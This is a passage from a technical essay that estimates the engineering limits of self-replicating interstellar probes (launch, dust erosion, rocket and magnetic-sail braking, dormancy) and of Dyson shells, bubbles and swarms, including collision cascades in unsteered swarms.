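Repair also takes a great deal of material. Freitas applied the spare-parts allowance from the Daedalus design to his factory. Over 500 years, the 346,000-tonne factory would need 154,000 tonnes of spares and repair shops, nearly half its own mass. The balloon-borne plants that collect fuel from the planet's atmosphere would need even more replacement. He assumes each lasts 19 years, so keeping about 21 in service for 500 years means building 560. These figures are guesses about machines that don't exist, but they show why a replicator has to devote much of its effort to maintaining itself.

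Accidents can also destroy machines that work perfectly. *Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) suggests that repeated hazards would hold back the spread of probes that could otherwise multiply exponentially. Peacock expects the number of survivors to fall off as a power of the number of threats, by analogy with patterns in scientific publishing and golf tournaments, but says the idea needs more study. The analogy fits a single species facing one threat after another better than it fits a branching population. If accidents destroy nine in ten probes but each survivor builds 20 more, the population still doubles every generation.

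That arithmetic assumes that the probes fail independently. Exact copying makes independent failure less likely, because every machine in the line inherits the same design. If a seal fails after 300 years, or a program mishandles an unusual kind of ore, the same flaw will be present in every machine. The checksum will not detect it, because it only checks that the copy matches the original.

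## Sending a probe to another star or galaxy and stopping it there

A replicator that works on one asteroid can spread to other stars only if something carries it there in working order and slows it down. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which is the payload, from the probe, which is everything that leaves the launcher. Their replicator weighs 30 grams, and the whole probe weighs up to 35 tonnes with its rockets and the fuel for stopping.

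Their targets are other galaxies, millions or billions of light-years away. A probe to a neighbouring star, only a few light-years away, could travel much more slowly, which would make several of the problems far easier.

### Launch

A rocket must push its own fuel, so its launch mass grows exponentially with its total change in speed. Stopping requires as large a change in speed as accelerating does. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) explains that a rocket that does both therefore needs the square of the mass ratio (launch mass divided by arrival mass) of a rocket that only accelerates. If a flyby needs 100 tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrives, stopping needs 10,000 tonnes.

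Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this by leaving the launcher at home. Electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams bring the probe up to speed, so it carries only the fuel it needs to stop. They assume that half the launcher's energy becomes the probe's kinetic energy.

They don't design the launcher, though they would find it "highly surprising" if none of the many published proposals worked. A rough calculation shows how large a gun would have to be. If the probe feels a constant acceleration a, the track needs a length of

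L = (γ − 1)c²/a, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 80 percent of the speed of light, the Lorentz factor γ is 5/3. With an acceleration of 40,000 times Earth's gravity, the track length L is 1.5 × 10^11 metres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A beam needs no track, but it has to stay focused on the probe over a similar distance.

### Dust on the way

The space between galaxies contains a little dust, and at these speeds a single grain can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that can survive the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules, and repair any lesser damage. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across, with a mass of 1.5 billionths of a gram, carries that much energy.

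The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The product dAρ is the average number of fatal hits on the journey. If hits happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−dAρ), so one probe in R survives.

The farthest galaxies that a probe at 99 percent of light speed could ever reach are 4.09 × 10^9 parsecs away, or 1.26 × 10^28 centimetres. (The preprint's text has 4.09 megaparsecs, a slip that would make the dust harmless.) With a cross-section of 1 square centimetre and 2.79 × 10^-28 dangerous grains per cubic centimetre,

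dAρ ≈ 3.5, so R ≈ 34.

Armstrong and Sandberg give a figure of 30.7 probes per galaxy and round it up to 40 to "guarantee" an arrival. But sending 40 only makes the average number of arrivals about one. If each probe has a 1 in 34 chance of arriving, the chance that none arrives is (33/34)^40, or about 30 percent. Raising the chance of at least one arrival to 99 percent would take about 155 probes for the farthest galaxies, and fewer for nearer ones. This would take about four times as much energy, which a civilisation with a star's power could supply.

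An error in the exponent would be much more serious. With ten times as much dust, R rises to about 10^15 probes per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that such an increase would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours. Because dust is much denser inside galaxies, they doubt that probes could start directly from the Sun and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way.

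The cross-section affects R just as strongly. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can fold itself to 1 square centimetre while it coasts. Their 15-tonne fusion probe, packed as densely as water, would then be 150 kilometres long. A probe 10 centimetres square would be only 1.5 kilometres long but would run into 100 times as much dust. At 80 percent of light speed, that would raise the average number of fatal hits over the longest journey from about 0.3 to about 30, if an impact with the energy of a grenade would still destroy the probe. The fusion design therefore seems to need shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light, disposable shield that flies ahead and ionises incoming grains, with a magnetic field on the probe to deflect the debris, but they don't include it in their calculations.

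### Braking with a rocket

For the rocket that stops the probe, the relativistic rocket equation applies:

Δv = c tanh((Isp/c) ln(m₀/m₁)).

Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass left afterwards, and Isp/c is the exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Solving for the mass ratio gives

m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(Δv/c) / (Isp/c)).

The exhaust speed, Isp, depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that turns into energy, through Isp/c = √(2η − η²), where c is the speed of light. For the fusion of deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, η is 0.00375. Armstrong and Sandberg reduce η by 5 percent to account for the rocket's structure and get an exhaust speed of 0.0843c.

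To stop from 80 percent of light speed, the rocket needs:

- artanh(0.8) = 1.0986
- 1.0986 / 0.0843 = 13.03
- e^13.03 ≈ 456,000
- 456,000 × 30 grams ≈ 14 tonnes

If the exhaust is 10 percent slower, at 0.0759c, the exponent rises to 14.48 and the probe's mass roughly quadruples to 58 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for other speeds and fuels show the same sensitivity.

| Rocket | Exhaust speed | Mass to stop 30 g from 50% of light speed | From 80% | From 99% |
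|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 0.567c | 79 grams | 208 grams | 3.2 kilograms |
| Fusion | 0.0843c | 20 kilograms | 13.6 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| Fission | 0.0397c | 31 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | more than Jupiter |

The fusion exhaust speed of 0.0843c is close to the theoretical maximum and would require almost all the energy to go into a perfectly directed exhaust. The published fusion designs that Bailer-Jones reviews have lower exhaust speeds. Daedalus, the design that Freitas adapted, would reach 0.033c, and the direct fusion drive, a 2019 concept, might reach 0.05c. At 0.05c, stopping the same 30 grams from 80 percent of light speed takes a probe of 105,000 tonnes. At 0.033c, it takes more than 8 billion tonnes.

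Deuterium and tritium are also an awkward fuel because about four-fifths of their fusion energy goes to a neutron. The neutron has no charge, so the magnetic field that serves as the rocket's nozzle cannot steer it. Fusing deuterium with helium-3 releases a charged proton instead and yields slightly more energy, but it requires a higher temperature, and helium-3 is very rare on Earth.

The engine has to shrink as well. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 5 percent of the rocket's mass for engine and structure, and they assume that the probe gradually throws this into the exhaust too, until only the replicator remains. By the same equation, when a fusion probe's mass has fallen to one kilogram, it is still moving at 29 percent of light speed. Its engine and tanks would then weigh about 50 grams and would still have to work. For comparison, an existing design for a fission-fragment rocket, which uses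 the pieces of split atoms as its exhaust, has a 110-tonne engine and an exhaust speed of only 1.7 percent of light speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg call the dust and the rockets' efficiency the most vulnerable part of their design, and they think their claim to be conservative may be weakest for the fission version. But they left out several things that could help, such as braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field. They also made little use of the expansion of the universe, which slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe sent to a distant enough galaxy could arrive almost at rest, so one of their versions weighs 1 kilogram and has no main rocket.

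### Six hours of sunlight

The title of *Eternity in six hours* comes from the fusion version. At 80 percent of light speed, a 15-tonne probe has 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, about one and a half times what humanity uses in a year. Probes at that speed could reach 762 million galaxies. With two probes for each, the total is about 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The power comes from a Dyson swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable energy, and the launcher loses half of that:

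1.37 × 10^30 J / (3.8 × 10^26 W × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

The launch time is proportional to the replicator's mass, since every extra gram of replicator adds about half a tonne to the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg also give the result for a 500-tonne replicator, an upper limit they take from Freitas's design. The other rows below use the same scaling.

| Replicator | Mass of each probe | Launch time for all galaxies |
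|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 15 tonnes | 6 hours |
| 1.4 kilograms (a human brain) | 700 tonnes | 12 days |
| 1 tonne | 500,000 tonnes | 23 years |
| 100 tonnes (NASA's lunar seed) | 50 million tonnes | 2,300 years |
| 500 tonnes | 250 million tonnes | 11,400 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg are right that even 11,400 years is insignificant on a cosmic scale, but it is a long time for anyone who expects a superintelligence to do all this soon after it is built. It takes that long because the probes are aimed at every galaxy at once. Launching a single probe with a 500-tonne replicator would use about four minutes of the same power, and the probe's descendants could build their own launchers. Expansion can therefore start with heavy replicators, provided that somebody can build, launch and stop a 250-million-tonne probe.

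The argument for 30 grams is based mostly on biology. Besides the acorn, Armstrong and Sandberg cite seeds weighing a millionth of a gram that grow into whole plants, and a theoretical design for a molecular assembler far lighter than a bacterium. Data would add little weight, because storage as dense as DNA holds almost 10^21 bits per gram, billions of times more than needed to describe NASA's lunar factory.

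The control system is harder to fit into 30 grams. Hein and Baxter estimated in 2018 that a spacecraft with computing power similar to a human brain's would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes if built between 2050 and 2060. They extrapolated from hardware trends, and the brain shows that something far lighter is physically possible. But a brain alone weighs nearly 50 times as much as the whole replicator, which also needs arms, sensors, a power source and equipment to process asteroid material chemically. Nobody knows whether such a machine needs computing power close to a brain's, and the 30-gram figure is an assumption that isn't based on a design.

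Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, considers far smaller machines, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in size, that collect atoms inside interstellar clouds and double in number every few years. The calculation counts the mass of the hydrogen they collect but assumes the machines have the density of graphene, which is made of carbon. They would have to find the carbon elsewhere or make it from hydrogen, and Osmanov gives no design for either.

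### Slower trips to nearby stars

At speeds suitable for reaching neighbouring stars, the exponent in the rocket equation is small. To stop from 10 percent of light speed, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 0.05c needs a mass ratio of about 7, and one with Daedalus's 0.033c needs about 21. A probe delivering a 500-tonne replicator, including its engine, would therefore weigh 3,700 to 10,500 tonnes before braking, or 28,000 to 220,000 tonnes at launch if the rocket also had to launch itself. Daedalus would have weighed more than 50,000 tonnes, so these masses are within the range engineers have studied on paper. The trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would take a little over 40 years.

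Fusion engines remain far beyond current technology. The Daedalus probe design would explode 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. Laser fusion experiments have so far released about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus would need. The National Ignition Facility, the American laboratory that first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers delivered, fired one or two pellets a day.

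Slower missions can use simpler engines. Bailer-Jones estimates that a fission-fragment rocket could reach Proxima Centauri in about a thousand years, on rather optimistic assumptions. According to Space Daily's *A newly formed nonprofit plans to launch the first spacecraft deliberately targeted* (2026), a nonprofit plans to launch a small craft called Fermi Explorer in 2029 with existing ion engines, for under $15 million. The craft would take almost 80,000 years to reach the outskirts of Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima.

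Dust between nearby stars wears a craft down gradually. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) calculates the damage on a trip to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. Dust would erode about half a millimetre of the surface by blasting craters and melting the material around them. Gas would damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres, mainly through heavy atoms such as oxygen and iron, but would damage graphite much less. The paper models the craft as a needle flying point first, which exposes as little surface as possible.

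*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) considers a swarm of thin, disc-like probes that fly edge-on. Each probe would hit a dust grain every 3.2 seconds on average, with an impact energy of about 0.04 joules. Turning face-on for eight days to film the approach would erode only about half a micron of surface, but at the probes' speed, grains could punch through the thin parts.

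A centimetre of graphite or quartz should stop all but the largest grains, according to Bailer-Jones, although nobody has tested this with dust at 5 to 10 percent of light speed. The shield is a minor addition to a large probe. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) cites a study that found the extra mass comparatively small for well-designed probes below about a fifth of light speed. Shielding is a major problem for a one-gram craft, because a centimetre of aluminium in front of a craft 1 centimetre wide weighs about 2 grams, by the figures in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025).

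### Light sails and Breakthrough Starshot

A light sail carries no fuel. Light reflecting off a mirror pushes it with only about 6.7 billionths of a newton per watt, so the sail must weigh very little and the laser must be extremely powerful. A 10-gram sail needs about 11 gigawatt-hours of laser light to reach 8.5 percent of light speed. The most powerful lasers that can run continuously produce about a megawatt and would take nearly 500 days to deliver that energy. Long before then, the sail would be so far away that the beam would spread to hundreds of kilometres across and mostly miss it. The laser therefore has to deliver its energy within minutes.

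Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, set out to develop a laser-driven sail. About 100 million small lasers would form a 100-gigawatt beam and push the sail for about ten minutes. The sail would be 4 or 5 metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and would carry a tiny instrument package. It would have to withstand an acceleration of 40,000 times Earth's gravity. About 20 years later, it would pass Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed and send back around 100 kilobytes of data.

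Starshot is now on hold. Milner had pledged $100 million, but Philip Lubin, the physicist whose proposal inspired the project, calculates that it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. James Benford, who led the project's sail team, puts the cost at $25 million in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026). He writes that the project paused in 2024 after meeting its first goal, which was to look for problems that would rule the idea out. He also says the results are at technology readiness level 2 on a nine-step scale, meaning that the concept exists on paper but experiments have yet to confirm it. As of March 2026, the project had not published its final report.

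The technology is far from ready, even by the sail team's own account. Benford (2026) acknowledges in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* that the laser array is about 100,000 times beyond the state of the art in size and power. Laser prices would also have to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to bring the total cost to around $10 billion. Lubin expects the work to take a large team 30 to 50 years.

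Research on sails continues. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, reports that one group has made a reflective membrane 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick, patterned with more than a billion tiny features. Williams (2026), in *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*, reports that engineering students at Cornell published results from two light-sail experiments that year.

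A light sail of this kind cannot deliver a replicator, because it has no way to stop and crosses the target system within hours. In principle, a laser at the destination could slow later arrivals, but an earlier probe would have to stop there by other means and build the laser.

### Braking without fuel

A probe can brake by turning its sail so that the target star's light pushes against its motion, one of the methods listed in *Propellantless space exploration* (2025). Sails that pass close to the Sun might eventually reach hundreds of kilometres a second, and braking at a similar star is the same process in reverse. Starlight could therefore stop a probe travelling at those speeds, but not one travelling at Starshot's 60,000 kilometres a second.

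Magnetic sails push against the thin gas between the stars. A large superconducting loop carries a strong current, and its magnetic field turns back the protons that the probe runs into. Each reflected proton takes away some momentum, so the braking force is

F = 2 A(v) n mₚ v²,

where n is the density of protons, mₚ is the mass of one, v is the probe's speed and A(v) is the area over which the field reflects them. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated the paths of protons near such a loop to find A(v). The reflecting area shrinks as speed rises, and it vanishes if the current is too weak: at 10 percent of light speed the loop needs at least 155,000 amperes. In a direct comparison with an earlier study, Gros found about a quarter of the reflecting area.

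A craft that brakes from 10 percent of light speed on the way to Proxima Centauri needs a loop 1,600 kilometres in radius and weighs about 1,500 tonnes. The journey takes 58 years; allowing 100 years reduces the mass to 400 tonnes. At one three-hundredth of light speed, a 1.5-tonne craft could reach the TRAPPIST-1 system, 39.5 light-years away, even through thinner gas, but the trip would take 12,000 years.

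Gros calls the Proxima requirements daunting, and they rule out magnetic braking for anything of Starshot's size. A smaller payload hardly helps, because most of the remaining mass is the loop, which must also be slowed down. Magnetic braking looks better for heavy replicators. Gros assumes the loop makes up about half of the 1,500 tonnes, which leaves about 750 tonnes for tethers and payload. That is enough for a replicator as heavy as Freitas's, and the whole craft weighs less than half as much as the lighter fusion version above.

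A magnetic sail alone would take a very long time to slow a probe to orbital speeds of 10 to 100 kilometres a second, because its force weakens as the probe slows down. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) proposes shortening this time by adding an electric sail, a set of charged wires that repels protons. Gros proposes using the magnetic sail down to 100 kilometres a second, then braking with the star's light or wind of particles. A replicator needs this final slowing because it has to land.

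### Starting up again

A probe must still work when it arrives. Voyager 1 has operated for almost 50 years, longer than a trip to Proxima Centauri would take at 10 percent of light speed, but it will probably stop within a few years. A magnetic-sail trip to TRAPPIST-1 would take about 240 times as long as Voyager 1 has operated. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, a trip of about 3 million years at 80 percent of light speed, and reaching the farthest galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take billions of years.

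Armstrong and Sandberg reason that if a probe's contents can lie inert for a trip between stars, they can probably lie inert between galaxies too. Some crystals on Earth have kept their structure for more than four billion years, which partly supports this. But a crystal, unlike a probe, has no moving parts or circuits to fail, and radiation damage adds up. Armstrong and Sandberg list the ability to function over very long periods among the fundamental limits that might make such travel impossible.

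There is little research on electronics for these timescales, and Hein and Baxter identified protecting an AI payload from radiation as a neglected problem. Gros cites work on self-healing transistors, in which a current heats the device and removes radiation damage. This could help a probe that has power during the cruise, as could the regular error checks that protect a replicator's instructions. But a small probe has almost no power between the stars. Starlight is too faint, batteries store too little energy, and devices that turn radioactive decay directly into electricity produce less than a thousandth of a watt from many grams of material.

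A dormant probe would also be hard to restart. A rocket that stops it from a large fraction of light speed has to fire long before it nears the target star, so the probe cannot rely on solar cells to wake it. Something on board must detect the approach and start a reactor after thousands or millions of years in the cold. A radioactive source could provide the energy for this, but isotopes that last that long produce very little power at any moment.

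Some fuels would also decay during the trip. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so a deuterium–tritium rocket would be useless even at the nearest star unless it made fresh tritium on arrival. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A fission probe that travelled for two billion years at half the speed of light would have less than a fifth of its uranium left, and the rocket equation allows almost no margin for that loss. Deuterium and helium-3 are stable.

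Finally, the replicator has to find a suitable asteroid, land on it and start mining without help. Hein and Baxter argued that a system trained on conditions in our solar system would do badly in surroundings unlike its training data. They had the pattern-recognition software of 2018 in mind, and current AI systems are much more general. But the replicator would have to run its AI on whatever hardware had survived the journey, and at Proxima Centauri it would have to wait eight and a half years for an answer to any question it sent home.

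## The possible forms of a Dyson sphere

Whether a Dyson sphere is possible depends on its form. When Dyson wrote in 1960 of a layer two or three metres thick, some readers pictured a solid shell around the Sun. According to *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020), Dyson replied the same year that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. Later writers added a version made of very light reflectors that hover instead of orbiting.

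| Form | What it consists of | What keeps it from falling into the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid shell | One solid structure all the way round | The stiffness of its own material |
| Swarm | Many separate collectors | Orbital motion |
| Bubble | Many very light reflectors that stay in place | The pressure of sunlight |

### Why a rigid shell fails

Spinning cannot hold up a shell, because its poles don't move in a circle and so get no support. The shell has to carry its own weight, like a dome. At the Earth's distance, the Sun's pull is only about 1/1,650 of gravity on the Earth's surface, but the shell would be 300 million kilometres across.

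The compressive stress in a thin shell of density ρ and radius R around the Sun is GMρ/2R, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. A shell as dense as water at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to withstand 440 gigapascals. The strongest steels fail at about 2 gigapascals, and a steel shell would be under eight times as much stress because steel is eight times denser than water.

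Buckling is a much worse problem. An empty drinks can crumples sideways long before its metal is crushed, and a thin shell does the same. A shell of thickness t buckles when the pressure on it exceeds roughly E(t/R)², where E is the stiffness of the material (its Young's modulus). The Sun's gravity exerts a pressure of GMρt/R². To stay up, the shell therefore needs

E > GMρ/t.

The radius cancels, so building the shell farther out doesn't help. For a shell 10 metres thick and as dense as water, the stiffness E must be about 10^13 gigapascals. That is nine orders of magnitude higher than the stiffness of carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms that is the stiffest material known. Wright argues that better chemistry is unlikely to produce a stiff enough material, because stiffness comes from the bonds between atoms and the bonds in carbon are already about as strong as bonds get. Making the shell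 100 kilometres thick out of a material like light foam would still leave it four orders of magnitude short of the required stiffness. That shell would also weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun, and its own gravity would crush it.

A rigid shell would also drift. Newton showed that the gravity of a uniform hollow sphere cancels everywhere inside it, so the shell and the Sun exert no net gravitational force on each other, even when the Sun is off centre. Wright shows that the pressure of sunlight cancels in the same way. No force would therefore bring a drifting shell back to the centre. A shell moving at one metre per second relative to the Sun would hit it after about 4,700 years.

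A shell's drift is easier to fix than its buckling. Thrusters could recentre the shell, or openings on one side could let light escape and push the shell the other way. If a planet as heavy as Jupiter came within one Earth–Sun distance of an equally heavy shell, the shell would use up its whole mass as propellant within a few hundred years, even if its thrusters used all the Sun's power. Without nearby planets, it could hold its position almost indefinitely. The only remedy for buckling is to make the shell so thin that sunlight supports its weight.

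### The bubble and its weight limit

Sunlight carries momentum, so it pushes on whatever it hits. At distance r from the Sun, light of total power L delivers L/4πr² watts per square metre. A perfect mirror facing the Sun reverses the light's momentum, which doubles the push, so the pressure on it is

2 × L/(4πr²c) = L/(2πr²c),

where c is the speed of light. If the mirror has a mass of σ per square metre, gravity pulls each square metre inward with a force of GMσ/r². The forces balance when

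σ = L/(2πGMc).

Sunlight and the Sun's gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so a mirror on which the two forces balance can hover at any distance from the Sun. Such a mirror would weigh 1.53 grams per square metre, about a fiftieth as much as office paper. A complete bubble of these mirrors at the Earth's distance would weigh 4.3 × 10^20 kilograms, less than half as much as the largest asteroid, Ceres, and about one four-millionth as much as Dyson's Jupiter-mass shell.

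Solar sails are the closest thing to a component of a Dyson sphere that anyone has flown. Japan's IKAROS spacecraft sailed on sunlight in 2010, and the Planetary Society launched LightSail 2 in 2019.

| Object | Grams per square metre | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| IKAROS, whole spacecraft | about 1,600 | 1,000 |
| LightSail 2, whole spacecraft | about 156 | 100 |
| LightSail 2, plastic film only | about 6 | 4 |
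| Perfect reflector that can hover | 1.53 | 1 |
| Bare aluminium, 15 nanometres thick | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The aluminium film comes from a 1979 thesis by Drexler. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) uses the same thickness for a film that still reflects well. The 200-nanometre membrane that one group has made for interstellar light sails would also be light enough, though it is only 60 millimetres square. The reflecting surface is therefore feasible, and the difficulty is adding a frame, controls and some way to use the light while keeping the total within about a gram and a half per square metre.

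A perfect mirror also collects no energy and can only send the light somewhere else, such as to a heavier power station in orbit. A panel that absorbs the light gets half as much push as a mirror, so its limit is about 0.77 grams per square metre. If it then radiates all its waste heat from the side facing away from the Sun, the recoil cancels two-thirds of that push, and the limit falls to roughly 0.26 grams. Radiating equally from both sides avoids the recoil but sends half the heat back towards the Sun.

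### Can a bubble stay in place?

A reflector in exact balance stays balanced at any distance from the Sun, so if something nudges it, it keeps drifting. The Sun's brightness also varies by about 0.1 percent over its 11-year cycle, and a surplus of that size lasting one year would move a balanced reflector at the Earth's distance about 3 million kilometres. The reflectors would therefore have to steer, which they could do by tilting to catch more or less light.

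McInnes, an engineer at the University of Glasgow, looked for arrangements that stay in place without steering. One is a stellar engine, a huge mirror that hovers on one side of a star. Light pushes the mirror away while gravity holds the two together, so the mirror slowly tows the star. A uniform disc-shaped mirror is always unstable, because gravity becomes the stronger force if it moves inward and light pressure becomes the stronger force if it moves outward.

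Putting nearly all the mass in a ring around the edge reverses this. As the ring moves closer, more of the Sun's pull on it points sideways, towards the centre of the ring, where pulls from opposite sides cancel. The backward pull weakens compared with the push of the light, so the light drives the mirror out again. The arrangement is also stable against sideways movement if the mirror's distance from the star is more than about 0.7 times its radius. At that limit the mirror catches about a fifth of the star's light. (McInnes gives a third, but a cone of the stated width covers only 21 percent of the sky around the star.)

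These results assume a rigid, perfectly reflecting disc that spins to keep facing the same way, and they cover only small disturbances. A real sheet of this size would be under compression, which a thin film can't withstand. McInnes shows that spinning the disc and varying its weight and reflectivity from centre to edge could remove the stress. But those changes also alter the forces on the disc, and he leaves its stability to future work. Nobody has yet shown that one design can be both stress-free and stable.

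The other arrangement is a bubble so crowded that its reflectors shade one another. A reflector that drifts outward has more neighbours between it and the Sun, so it gets less light and falls back, while one that drifts inward gets more light, which pushes it back out. The outer reflectors must be lighter than the inner ones because they are more shaded. Where only 5 percent of the direct sunlight gets through, a mirror could weigh no more than 0.08 grams per square metre, about twice the weight of the bare aluminium film.

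This mechanism depends heavily on how the model treats the blocked light. Light that the inner reflectors stop must eventually leave the bubble, as scattered light or as heat, and it pushes on the outer reflectors as it passes. McInnes represents this background as a constant outward push, or as no push at all if both faces of each reflector are alike, and finds that it can destabilise the bubble's outer edge. In a steady state, however, the total power flowing outward through every layer equals the Sun's output. If the outer reflectors respond to scattered light and heat roughly as they do to direct sunlight, the total push again weakens with the square of the distance, and most of the extra stability disappears.

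McInnes also finds that the bubble's own gravity helps to hold it together. For a single-layer bubble at the Earth's distance, this effect is so weak that, by his formula, a displaced reflector would take about 40,000 years to swing out and back, so a working bubble would still need to steer. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) calls the hovering design elegant but notes that wear in the reflectors or their controls could upset the balance.

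### The swarm and its covering fraction

Each collector in a swarm stays up by orbiting the Sun, which requires no new physics and puts no limit on its mass. A swarm can also start small. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points out that the first collectors can supply power for making more, whereas an unfinished shell would be liable to drift into the Sun.

The covering fraction is the share of the Sun's light that the swarm intercepts. Everything humans have launched so far has a tiny covering fraction. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimated that the solar panels then in orbit covered very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

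While a swarm is sparse, its covering fraction is simply the collectors' total area divided by the area of a sphere at their distance. Call this ratio τ. As the swarm fills up, collectors begin to pass in front of one another. If their positions are random, the share of light they catch is

1 − e^(−τ).

| Collector area compared with a full sphere (τ) | Covering fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 percent |
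| 0.5 | 39 percent |
| 1 | 63 percent |
| 2 | 86 percent |
| 3 | 95 percent |
| 4.6 | 99 percent |

Randomly placed collectors would shade one another, so enough of them to tile the whole sphere would catch only about 63 percent of the light. Raising that share to 99 percent would take more than three additional spheres' worth of collectors. Careful scheduling could reduce the shading, but the geometry of orbits limits how much. Every orbit lies in a plane through the Sun, so collectors on circular orbits of the same size but in different planes must cross each other's paths twice per orbit.

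### Collisions

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what happens to a swarm that nobody steers. Lacki, an astronomer at Oxford, wanted to know whether abandoned swarms could last long enough for astronomers to find them. If the orbits are random, a collector can expect its first hit after roughly

collision time ≈ orbital period / covering fraction.

Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days. As a rule of thumb, an unguided swarm at Mercury's distance would therefore have a collision time of about 88 days at full coverage, or 8,800 days (24 years) at 1 percent. Lacki's fuller formula for a thick, fully random swarm divides these times by 2π, which gives 14 days and just under four years.

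The collision time is how long an average collector goes before it collides with another, but collisions somewhere in the swarm begin at once. At 1 percent coverage, a swarm of one-square-kilometre collectors would have about 400 trillion members. Even with a collision time of 24 years, hundreds of thousands of collisions would occur every second.

Each collision makes the next more likely. Lacki assumes that shattering a collector takes 100 kilojoules per kilogram, somewhat more than for today's satellites. Objects at Mercury's distance move at 48 kilometres a second, which gives each kilogram about 11,000 times the energy needed to shatter a kilogram of collector. A fragment with a ten-thousandth of a collector's mass can therefore destroy it.

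In Lacki's simulations, the first crashes produce mostly dust, which is too fine to shatter a collector but blasts craters in it. These impacts throw out larger pieces, big enough to destroy other collectors. This collisional cascade runs much faster than the collision time suggests. Applying his formulas at Mercury's distance gives the following times.

| | Full coverage | 10 percent | 1 percent |
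|---|---|---|---|
| Collision time, rule of thumb | 88 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| Collision time, fuller formula | 14 days | 4.6 months | 3.8 years |
| Time for the cascade to destroy most collectors | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |

The cascade times are rough because Lacki treats the swarm as evenly mixed and assumes the same strength and collision speed for every object. Stronger materials would slow the cascade but couldn't prevent it. He estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts above about 11 kilometres a second, well below orbital speeds in the inner solar system. The fragments would grind one another down until they were about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and sunlight would then blow them out of the solar system.

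### Keeping a swarm in order

Ordered orbits can make the first collisions gentler. Lacki suggests arranging the collectors in circular belts, each slightly larger and more tilted than the last. Neighbouring belts then move in nearly the same direction, so a collector that strays into the next belt would hit the collectors there at low speed. In collisions below about 0.3 kilometres a second, they would bounce or suffer minor damage instead of shattering.

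Lacki finds that arranging collectors in belts of similar orbits doesn't lengthen the collision time. The collectors approach one another more slowly, but they are also packed into a smaller volume, and the two effects cancel. Slow collisions also pass momentum from belt to belt until some collectors move fast enough to start a cascade. Wide gaps between belts, which he compares to firebreaks, would slow this down. So would surfaces that hook together on contact, though every pair that sticks leaves a hole in the coverage.

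The planets would disturb even a perfectly ordered swarm. The pull of a planet like Jupiter can turn a steeply tilted circular orbit into a long, flattened one and back. A swarm that covers the whole sky can't avoid this effect, because it needs steeply tilted orbits. Lacki puts a full cycle at about 150,000 years for an object at the Earth's distance. As an alternative, McInnes mentions that light pressure can lift the orbits of very light collectors into a stack of parallel circles that never cross.

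Active steering takes little force. Moving a collector sideways by one kilometre within a day requires changing its speed by only about one centimetre a second. At Mercury's distance, a reflective panel weighing one kilogram per square metre could gain about two metres a second in a day by tilting against the sunlight, so fuel is not the main constraint.

Failures are much harder to deal with. If one collector in a million lost control each year, a full swarm of square-kilometre collectors at Mercury's distance would have about 40 billion failures a year. Each failed collector would be likely to hit something within about two weeks unless its neighbours dodged. At 1 percent coverage, there would be about 400 million failures a year, and a repair craft would have several years to reach each one. The neighbours would also have to dodge fragments, many of which may be too small to track.

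Lacki's result therefore means that a swarm needs maintenance from the start and for as long as it exists. An active industry could provide this, because it would repair its collectors as it repairs everything else. But a breakdown in control lasting days could destroy a dense swarm. This is a strong reason to stop at a few percent coverage. Even 1 percent would supply about 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses.

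### Why a sphere cannot hide its heat

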